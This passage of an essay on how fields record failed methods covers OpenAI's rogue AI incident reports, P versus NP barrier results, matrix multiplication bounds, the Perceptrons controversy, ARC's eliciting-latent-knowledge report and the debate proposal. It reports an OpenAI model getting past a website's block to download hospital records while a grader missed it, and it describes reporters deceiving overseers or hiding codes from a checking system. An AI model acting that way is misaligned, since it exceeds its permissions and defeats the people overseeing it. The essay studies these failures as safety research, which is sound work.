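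*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October. The four most recently published all dated from June, but OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. A deadline of six or 12 days is little help if incidents go unnoticed for months. The 19 cases also do not give an incident rate, for the same reason that pilots' reports do not.

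### Misbehaviour and failed remedies

In one of the June cases, an OpenAI model was trying to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records, even though its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI system, which was grading the work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, has argued that failures like this can make things worse, because a model that cheats undetected is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again.

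As with a failed experiment, knowing that such an incident happened is not enough to know its cause. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have been cautioning that basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Chen accepted part of this criticism but said that the models had also improved faster than the company expected. Whether people blame the controls or the training will determine whether they build a better barrier around the model or try to change its goals.

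The incident also shows that the automated grader, a safeguard in daily use, was not good enough. That is valuable to know, but these records rarely come closer than this to describing a failed remedy. The AI Incident Database, Krakovna's list and OpenAI's reports mainly record how systems misbehave. A team that wants to stop a model from bypassing access controls also needs to know which training methods and monitors others have tried, and how those failed. Researchers sometimes publish that information with the methods they propose, but incident reports seldom include it.

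OpenAI listed its responses to the hospital case and other incidents. It strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Because it made these changes together, a drop in incidents would not show which of them had worked. Other companies may copy a change that doesn't help unless OpenAI tests each one separately and reports any that failed.

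## Complexity theory: proofs that a method cannot work

When an experiment fails, it can be unclear whether the idea or its execution was at fault. Theoretical computer scientists can sometimes settle this with a barrier result, a proof that a certain kind of method cannot solve a given problem. They publish these proofs at leading conferences and win prizes for them. In 2007 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich received the Gödel Prize, one of the field's highest honours, for showing why the techniques behind a decade of successes would probably never resolve P versus NP, the field's most famous problem.

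Researchers don't have to be paid for such reports, as they would be in Akcigit and Liu's scheme, because a theorem earns the usual academic credit. But they get that credit for explaining why a method fails. A theorist who tries a method on a hard problem and makes no progress has no more to publish than a psychologist with a null result.

### P versus NP

The famous problem in complexity theory is whether two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and NP, are the same. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a large sudoku grid can be completed. Checking a completed grid is easy, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows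 exponentially with the size of the grid.

Every problem in P is also in NP. If every problem in NP were also in P, all of them would have fast solutions, and most modern cryptography would be breakable in principle. Most researchers believe the classes differ. Theorists first posed the question in 1971, and it was still open in early December 2026.

### Relativization

Theorists first tried techniques from logic. In a typical proof, one program runs another as a sealed box, looking only at its output, and then does the opposite. Alan Turing used this idea in 1936 to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop. Later theorists used it to prove that computers can solve more problems in n³ steps than in n².

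A proof like this still works if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step, because the proof doesn't depend on how the programs work internally. Theorists say that such a proof relativizes. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

Their first oracle solves any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. With this oracle, P equals NP. A search for a solution can try every candidate in turn, reusing the same memory each time. Because the search needs little memory, a program can get its result from the oracle in one step instead of running it. This holds even if checking a candidate requires the oracle, because a computer can work out the oracle's answers with a similar amount of memory.

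The second oracle holds a hidden list of strings of zeros and ones, and a program has to determine whether the list contains any string of length n. If the program is given such a string, it can confirm with one query that the string is on the list, but otherwise it has to ask about one string at a time. When n is 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible strings, and a program limited to n³ queries can ask about only a million of them.

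Baker, Gill and Solovay built the list so that every fast program would give a wrong answer for at least one length. For each program, they picked a new length and ran the program, answering "no" to all its queries about strings of that length. If the program's output was that the list had no string of that length, they added one that the program had not queried. If the output was that the list had one, they added none. P and NP therefore differ with this oracle.

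A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also apply with the first oracle, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would also apply with the second, where they differ. Therefore, no relativizing proof can settle the question. This barrier does not depend on any unproved assumption, and it has no bearing on which answer is right. A successful proof must use some fact about how computation works internally.

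### Natural proofs

In the 1980s theorists turned to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Showing that some problem in NP needs circuits larger than any polynomial would separate P from NP. They proved such results for restricted circuits, such as those with only a few layers of gates, but could not extend them to circuits in general.

Razborov and Rudich offered an explanation in 1994. They noticed that the successful proofs found a property that no function with small circuits has, then showed that the hard function has it. These properties were also common among functions in general, and a computer given the complete table of a function's outputs could test for them in time polynomial in the size of the table. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

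A natural proof that worked against general circuits would also break codes. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but no efficient test can tell apart from random functions. The property used in the proof would provide such a test, because many random functions would have it and no pseudorandom function would.

This barrier therefore assumes that sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The assumption is stronger than the statement that P and NP differ, because no such functions would exist if P equalled NP. People who trust modern cryptography have to accept both that the classes differ and that a natural proof against general circuits will not show it. The barrier does not apply to proofs that use a rare property or one that is hard to recognise.

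### Algebrization

Around 1990 theorists found a way past relativization by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomials give the right answers when the variables are 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate them at points such as x = 7, which have no meaning in logic. The values at these extra points help to expose a false claim about a long calculation. Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, used this method to prove that an untrusted but very powerful computer can convince a weak one of the answer to any problem solvable in polynomial memory. That statement is false with some oracles, so Shamir's proof does not relativize.

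In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method has a similar limit. They let one of the two classes being compared use an extended oracle, which can also evaluate a polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on zeros and ones. Shamir's theorem still holds under this change. But P and NP are again equal with some of these oracles and different with others, so a proof that goes beyond relativization only by using polynomials in this way cannot settle whether P equals NP. Like the 1975 barrier, this one needs no unproved assumption.

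### Screening a claimed proof

The barriers let an expert reject a claimed proof without finding its mistake. The expert supposes that every program in the argument can use the first oracle from 1975, then checks whether each step still holds. If every step does, the argument also "proves" a false statement, so it contains an error. The author can reply by naming a step that fails when the programs have the oracle, but an author who has never considered this probably has no such step. Aaronson's 2008 list of signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong includes a conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper does not mention.

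Experts applied a related test in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard circulated a long manuscript claiming to prove that P and NP differ. Commenters on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog asked whether the manuscript's reasoning about a hard logic puzzle would also apply to an easy one. It appeared to, because the solutions to one puzzle that computers can solve quickly with ordinary algebra are arranged in much the same pattern. Others found gaps in the proof, and within a few weeks hardly any expert thought it could be saved.

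An argument can avoid all three barriers and still be wrong. Progress is possible despite the barriers. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a new lower bound for one class of circuits with an argument that avoids all three. He first found a faster algorithm for analysing those circuits, then used it to obtain the bound.

A larger advance came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had considered this problem a warm-up since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n grid of numbers. Subtracting some of the products instead of adding them gives the determinant, which circuits of polynomial size can compute using only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's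 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)). This eventually exceeds every polynomial n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than k log n. The result does not contradict the three barriers, which concern ordinary computation with zeros and ones.

### The limits of the laser method

Researchers also proved barriers for the main method of speeding up matrix multiplication, and a better method has since appeared. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.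 Many researchers expected someone to reach 2 eventually.

For decades, nearly all progress on faster matrix multiplication came from the laser method. It starts with a computation that takes few operations but is not quite matrix multiplication, combines many copies of it, and sets some variables to zero so that only separate matrix products remain. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a good starting computation and reached an exponent of about 2.376 in 1990. Later researchers mostly analysed larger numbers of copies.

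In *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014), Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that continuing in exactly this way would gain hardly anything, and that a wide class of variants could never reach an exponent of 2. In 2018, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams extended the result to a large family of starting computations similar to Coppersmith and Winograd's, showing that none could get below a fixed exponent greater than 2, even with more general ways of extracting the matrix products.

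These researchers were also among the method's most successful users. Le Gall had set a record in 2014, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams set the next one in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020). The NASA managers feared that admitting a mistake would make them look incompetent, but proving the limits of one's own method doesn't carry that risk, because the proof takes as much skill as an improvement would.

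People can read too much into a proved limit, as some think happened after *Perceptrons*. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the 2020 record as the furthest the method could go. But the tightest of the 2014 limits applied only to one way of analysing the method. Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou changed a step in that analysis and got slightly below the limit in 2022. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports that further refinements had lowered the exponent to 2.371177 by 2026.

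### The exponent is 9/4

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by an unreleased model that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which takes little computation. The product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients, and a computer can recover them all from the product's values at a + b − 1 points, using one multiplication per point.

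The original proof establishes that fast algorithms exist without providing one, as Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes. Pass then constructed one explicitly. In the basic step, a single polynomial A has to multiply many others. Pass packs the others into c combinations, each just one coefficient longer than the originals, and multiplies each combination by A. When the results are added with suitable shifts, most terms cancel and leave a gap, which has room for part of another product. The c multiplications thus yield c + 1 complete products and the middle part of one more. By repeating this in many variables, Pass can reach any exponent above:

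(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is 10, this is about 2.367, which is lower than the laser method's record. As c grows, it approaches 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use, because the constant factors that the exponent leaves out are enormous.

The new method does not start from Coppersmith and Winograd's computation or its relatives, so it falls outside the classes that Ambainis and colleagues and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had ruled out. It is covered by a more general barrier, which Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam had proved for every method that builds on a single starting computation. The exponent cannot be less than twice the computation's irreversibility, a measure of how much is lost in building it from separate multiplications and then extracting separate multiplications from it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg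 and Zuiddam, 2026) shows that the irreversibility for OpenAI's method is at most log(2a − 1) / log a, where a is the number of coefficients in the polynomials. The limit is therefore at most about 2.20 when a is 1,000, and it falls towards 2 as a grows, so it does not rule out an exponent of 2.25.

Later in October, Amanov and colleagues also proved a barrier for the new method. They listed the five kinds of step in the proof and the four rules for combining them, then gave every computation a value. A set of r separate multiplications has value r, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices has value n^(9/4). None of the steps or rules can increase a computation's value, so multiplying the matrices with only these steps and rules takes at least n^(9/4) multiplications.

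This record of a method's limits is unusually helpful because it includes a test for new ideas. An extra step can help beat 9/4 only if it turns some computation into one with a higher value. A researcher can check this before spending months on the idea.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The paper also states that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, compared with 100 million entries in the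 answer and a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method.

After a barrier result, researchers can still look for a different method, but this proof shows that no method can reach a lower exponent, including the 2 that some had hoped for. Maier suggests that the proof also explains why progress stalled near 2.37, but that seems doubtful because 2.37 is well above the true value. The limits on the laser method are a better explanation.

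### Did the barriers guide the search?

Anyone who knew about the barriers had a good reason to try a different starting computation, and the October proof does use one. But it is unclear whether the barriers influenced OpenAI's model. Maier, Pass, and Amanov and colleagues explain how the proof works, not how the model found it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research problems and that the results it selected for release each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The model may well have learned about the barriers in training, but that is not evidence that it used them, and human researchers had known about them for years without finding the new method.

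The November paper also contained a result that OpenAI had not pointed out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams, now at MIT, found it while reading the proof. The theorem about lists implies that the size of a Boolean circuit that tests whether n items are all different must grow faster than n. All earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were proportional to n. OpenAI's computer-checked proof did not include the step from its networks to ordinary circuits, but *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a computer-checked version of that step on 5 December.

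The new circuit bound is only n times a power of log n, while separating P from NP through circuits would require a bound larger than any polynomial. Zamir said, as an illustration, that a chance he had put at 1% the day before might now be 5%. Aaronson had not expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. After seeing a proof of the former, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". Any such proof will need at least one step that neither relativizes nor algebrizes. If it works by showing that some problem in NP needs large circuits, it also cannot be natural unless the cryptographic assumption is false.

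## Perceptrons: a proved limit read as the end of a research line

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that a simple kind of neural network cannot recognise certain patterns. Most AI researchers then neglected neural networks for more than a decade, including kinds the proofs did not cover. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so this looks like premature abandonment on a large scale. The history is less clear than the common account, which blames the book. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), an article in a university magazine, still describes the book as the trigger for the first "AI winter".

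### What a single unit cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. Its basic part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure eventually finds weights that classify every training example correctly, if such weights exist.

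For some tasks they don't. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the task of outputting 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, a single unit has to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

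Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ cannot be negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy every row.

Adding a unit that detects when both inputs are 1 solves the problem. Its output gets a weight of −2, and the original inputs each get a weight of 1. The total is then 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so a threshold of one half separates the two cases.

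### What Minsky and Papert proved

People often retell the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot compute XOR. But the machines that Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed have a layer of detectors, which can do the job of the extra unit. Each detector looks at some of the points in a black-and-white picture and outputs 1 or 0. If the detectors' outputs are φ₁ to φₙ and their weights are α₁ to αₙ, the machine outputs 1 exactly when:

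α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ > θ

Training changes the weights and the threshold, but not the detectors. If a detector could do any calculation on the whole picture, a single one could do the entire job and there would be no limit to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore studied machines with restricted detectors. In some, each detector could cover only a small patch of fixed width. In others, each detector could depend on only a limited number of points, and they called the largest such number the perceptron's order. XOR needs an order of only two.

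Recognizing a convex figure is easy. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so detectors that each depend on three points are enough, however large the picture. Parity, or whether the number of black points is odd or even, is as hard as possible, because at least one detector has to depend on every point. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece is also hard. On a 100-by-100 grid, it takes detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points.

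For detectors that see only small patches, the proof about connected figures works like the one for XOR. It uses figures made of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins either the top two bars or the bottom two. The figure is connected if the strokes join different pairs, but if they join the same pair, the remaining bar is separate.

Suppose both strokes start at the top, so the figure is in two pieces and the machine's total is at or below the threshold. Moving either stroke down on its own connects the figure, so it has to raise the total above the threshold. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so moving both strokes raises the total by the sum of the two increases, which also puts it above the threshold. The machine therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though it is in two pieces again.

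Minsky and Papert also examined how practical it was to train a perceptron when suitable weights existed. For some tasks, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest had to grow faster than exponentially with the number of points. Training time could grow that fast too, and Rosenblatt's guarantee that training would eventually succeed then had little practical value.

All these theorems still hold, but none of them shows that networks with several layers of trainable weights are useless. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about those networks. Near the end of the book, they called it an important problem "to elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that somebody might yet discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), examines this passage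 closely.

In a 1971 report to funders, Minsky and Papert wrote that virtually nothing was known about machines whose detectors are themselves threshold units, but they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Parity is a counterexample. For a picture with n points, let n detectors test whether at least one point is black, at least two, and so on up to n. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs in order, starting with addition, gives 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even.

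### Who had already left

The best evidence that the book stopped research comes from researchers who were active at the time. In 1981 Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, also recalled its discouraging effect. Their agreement carries some weight because Minsky was boasting about the effect while Grossberg was complaining about it.

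The dates suggest that the book played a smaller role. Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers and found that two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had taken its learning method into signal processing, where it worked well for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966 and moved into robotics. Rosenblatt led the third group, and his main funder was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969.

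Funding was also becoming scarcer for reasons unrelated to perceptrons. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. A colleague at Cornell blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants. It took effect at about the same time as the book appeared, so a fall in funding after 1969 is weak evidence that either one caused it. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

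However, Minsky and Papert began their study in about 1963, and Olazaran notes that many of their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. The early departures show that the book's publication did not start the decline, but its arguments may already have discouraged the people who left.

The machine learning researcher Léon Bottou (2017) wrote the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*. He would rather ask what its authors understood that later researchers missed than whether the book ended the research, which he considers the wrong question. He also recalls that neural network research declined again after its revival in the 1980s and came back two decades later as deep learning. No famous impossibility proof preceded that second decline.

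### How the result came to cover all neural networks

Researchers on the losing side pointed out at the time that the theorems were narrow. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, wrote in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also argued that failing at parity hardly counted against a model of human perception, because nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

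These replies had little influence. Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), attributes the sweeping interpretation of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence out of explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Its leaders had money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency and good access to computers. In 1976 two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. That argument was partly circular, since one reason for the lack of competitors was that so many people had left the field.

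Olazaran's interviews show that nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers, which was a serious technical problem. He is right that the theorems did not imply that the problem was insoluble, and that the people involved supplied that conclusion. But given this problem, readers need not share his starting view that, because a scientific dispute itself decides which side is technically superior, such superiority can never explain why the dispute ends.

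Minsky and Papert's accounts of their own part changed over time. In 1981, while neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky's only regret was that the book had been "too good" and left nothing for students to do. By 1988 neural networks had returned to favour, and Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead when it had shown "something much less than this". He said more than half of it was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. Papert blamed the tendency in AI culture to seek a single verdict on each kind of machine, but he admitted to "some hostility" and to having wanted to stop the waste of money on misleading applications. Olazaran observes that by then both men had an interest in playing down their association with the rejection of neural networks.

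Neural network research continued through the 1970s under researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain, though their work was often closer to psychology or brain research than to AI. David Rumelhart, who helped lead the revival, remembered these researchers as isolated from one another and barely visible to the rest of AI.

### Backpropagation

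To train a network with several layers, researchers have to work out how much each weight in the early layers contributed to an error in the output. Threshold units make this hard because their output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect. In backpropagation, researchers replace the jump with a smooth curve, which lets them calculate how a tiny change in any weight would alter the error. They work backwards from the output one layer at a time, then adjust every weight to reduce the error. Paul Werbos described the method in his doctoral thesis in 1974, but few AI researchers took notice until Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

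One of their demonstrations was a small network that learned XOR. Papert noted that it needed 2,232 training steps, each showing it one of the four possible inputs, and questioned whether this was impressive. He and Minsky warned that the whole revival rested on toy problems and that such networks would perform poorly on larger problems. This second pessimistic judgement also proved wrong. Much larger networks trained by backpropagation now underlie most of AI.

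### Leaving without hindsight

Nobody in 1966 knew that backpropagation would work. Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and making them bigger seldom helped. Widrow had a more useful application for his learning method, and it is hard to call his decision a mistake. Denicoff had often heard researchers say that one more year or another million dollars would have been enough, and a funder can't believe every such claim.

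Hardware may have been another good reason to leave neural network research. In a discussion of Yuxi Liu's online essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argued that special hardware for neural networks would have been very expensive, because a network uses all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program reuses the same few components. Another participant estimated in reply that a purpose-built machine of the 1960s could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, or 10⁸ operations a second. TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, so such a machine could have trained it in two or three days. Papert thought that the demonstrations of the 1980s could have run in 1970 "with ease". So small experiments were probably affordable, but useful products may not have been, and researchers lacked a training method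 for either.

Most groups can sensibly leave a line of research with poor results, but it can still be a mistake for nearly everyone to leave. A group may leave just because other work looks more promising, whereas a belief that the line is impossible also discourages the few people who might have continued on a small budget. The theorems did not justify that belief about networks with several layers. Nobody can say how much sooner backpropagation would have caught on if more people had been looking for it, but judging by Werbos's thesis, it could have been years.

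### What a better record would have contained

A short record of the result about connected figures could have prevented some of the confusion. It would specify that the proof excludes only machines that take one weighted vote among detectors, each of which sees a patch of fixed width, and that it assumes no detector can see both ends of the figure. It would also list networks with several trained layers as an open question, along with the result that would justify returning to neural networks.

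Most of this was already in the book. Minsky and Papert defined their machines precisely, labelled their view about more layers as an opinion, and named a discovery that would change that opinion. Many people knew only a simplified version of the result, so the limits of a result have to be in the sentence that others will repeat, not 200 pages later.

The book gave readers little help in judging how far to trust the opinion. Papert later recalled that he and Minsky sometimes took years to prove an intuition about perceptrons or find it seriously flawed, even though they knew these machines extremely well. They wrote in the introduction that they would have liked to leave traces of all the false tracks they had followed, but there were too many. A list of their failed hunches would have given readers a reason not to rely on a hunch about more complicated machines.

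Their condition for reopening the question was also too demanding. They suggested that a powerful theorem might be found, like Rosenblatt's guarantee for the simple perceptron. Backpropagation has no such guarantee and can settle on weights that don't solve the problem, but it works often enough to be useful. A better condition would have been any general method that could train a two-layer network to compute XOR, and then parity on more and more points. Anyone with a small computer could have checked that.

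## Alignment theory: proposals published with their counterexamples

Some alignment theorists publish their failed ideas along with the reasons they fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a series of strategies for one unsolved problem and, for each one, a situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released the report in December 2021 and then offered outsiders prizes for better strategies.

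### The diamond and the camera

The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of security equipment, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. It chooses its actions using a predictor, a model trained to forecast what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos and approve the plans that look good.

A plan might look good because the diamond is safe, or because the system has tampered with the camera. If it has tampered with the camera, the predictor must have taken that into account to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it contains that information. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts when people cannot check them.

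Christiano and his co-authors work on the problem by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker invents a test case, which specifies how the predictor works and how people answer questions about the videos, then describes a dishonest model that the strategy could produce. The builder can object that the case is inconsistent or that training would produce an honest model instead. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The case can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because the aim is a strategy that will still work on much more capable models.

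These test cases avoid Duhem's problem with failed experiments, since there is no code that could have a bug and the breaker states the assumptions that matter. But a counterexample is weaker than a barrier result, because it defeats only one strategy or a family of similar ones, and the argument is usually informal. Christiano and colleagues compare this kind of argument to a rough proof that a mathematician expects to be able to make precise if necessary.

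### One strategy and three repairs

The simplest strategy is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple scenes, where they are sure of the answers, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones.

The breaker replies that this training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor knows into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple scenes people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favor the honest one. If the system later fools the camera in a way nobody would notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

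The builder's first repair is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now makes mistakes in training, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, does not. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

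The second repair is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world before those people supply the answers. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. The breaker objects that a model that predicts how proteins fold could be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain why. The predictor may therefore contain information that people could not learn on a similar budget, even with help.

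The third repair has a computer search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This might uncover everything the predictor has learned, but the picture that predicts best may not include familiar things like diamonds, so someone who adopted it could forecast the video and still be unable to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data would not be enough, and turned to ways of making training favour the direct translator. Someone who has the same first idea can read in the ELK report why it fails and start from the third or fourth version. Minsky and Papert wished they could leave traces of their false tracks in *Perceptrons*, and the ELK report consists largely of such traces.

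### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a world in which the known strategies fail. One is that after the tampering, no further action can reveal that anything is wrong. A strategy would earn between $5,000 and $50,000 if defeating it required a new assumption. ARC also offered money for new counterexamples, much as Akcigit and Liu had imagined a mediator paying for failures.

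*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that eight of 25 entrants won a total of $70,000 in the first round. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that, by the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize.

ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described the counterexamples that defeat each family. Some entrants noticed that a direct translator's answers depend on what really happened, while a human simulator's depend only on the video, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

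Others therefore proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could encode the information that system needs in its choice of words. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter could still hide a code in answers that the video does not constrain, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

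ARC gave honourable mentions to entries that the simple code defeats and prizes to those that only the subtler code defeats, because the subtler code depends on an extra pessimistic assumption about the world. Readers can therefore see which ideas fail only under that assumption. One entrant, in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, agreed that hidden codes were the proposal's biggest flaw and published an expanded version with replies to the counterexamples.

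Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how similar they would be. Of the 29 credits to people or teams in its list of prize-winning strategies, 16 are for versions of one idea, which was to make the reporter useful to another AI system. The original report could not prevent this duplication, because the entrants were working at the same time and ARC summarised the entries only after the deadline.

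The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned that entries that did not win a prize were not necessarily poor. It also did not post every submission, so some ideas outside its main families may be hard to find. ARC later released a paper on how to formalise reasoning that presumes things are unrelated until someone finds a connection, another open problem that had become central to its approach to ELK.

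### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Theorists have also kept a good record of what goes wrong with debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in short turns before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge might not have to follow the whole argument, because each debater can point to the weakest step in the other's case. In theory, a judge with little computing power could settle any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, as in Shamir's theorem. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

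*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests with people as debaters and judges. It lists the many tricks that dishonest debaters found and the rules introduced to stop them. For example, debaters made vague claims and later picked whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the new rules let an opponent question a copy of an AI debater saved earlier in the debate, which does not know how the debate continued.

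Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for one trick, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where it is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake either.

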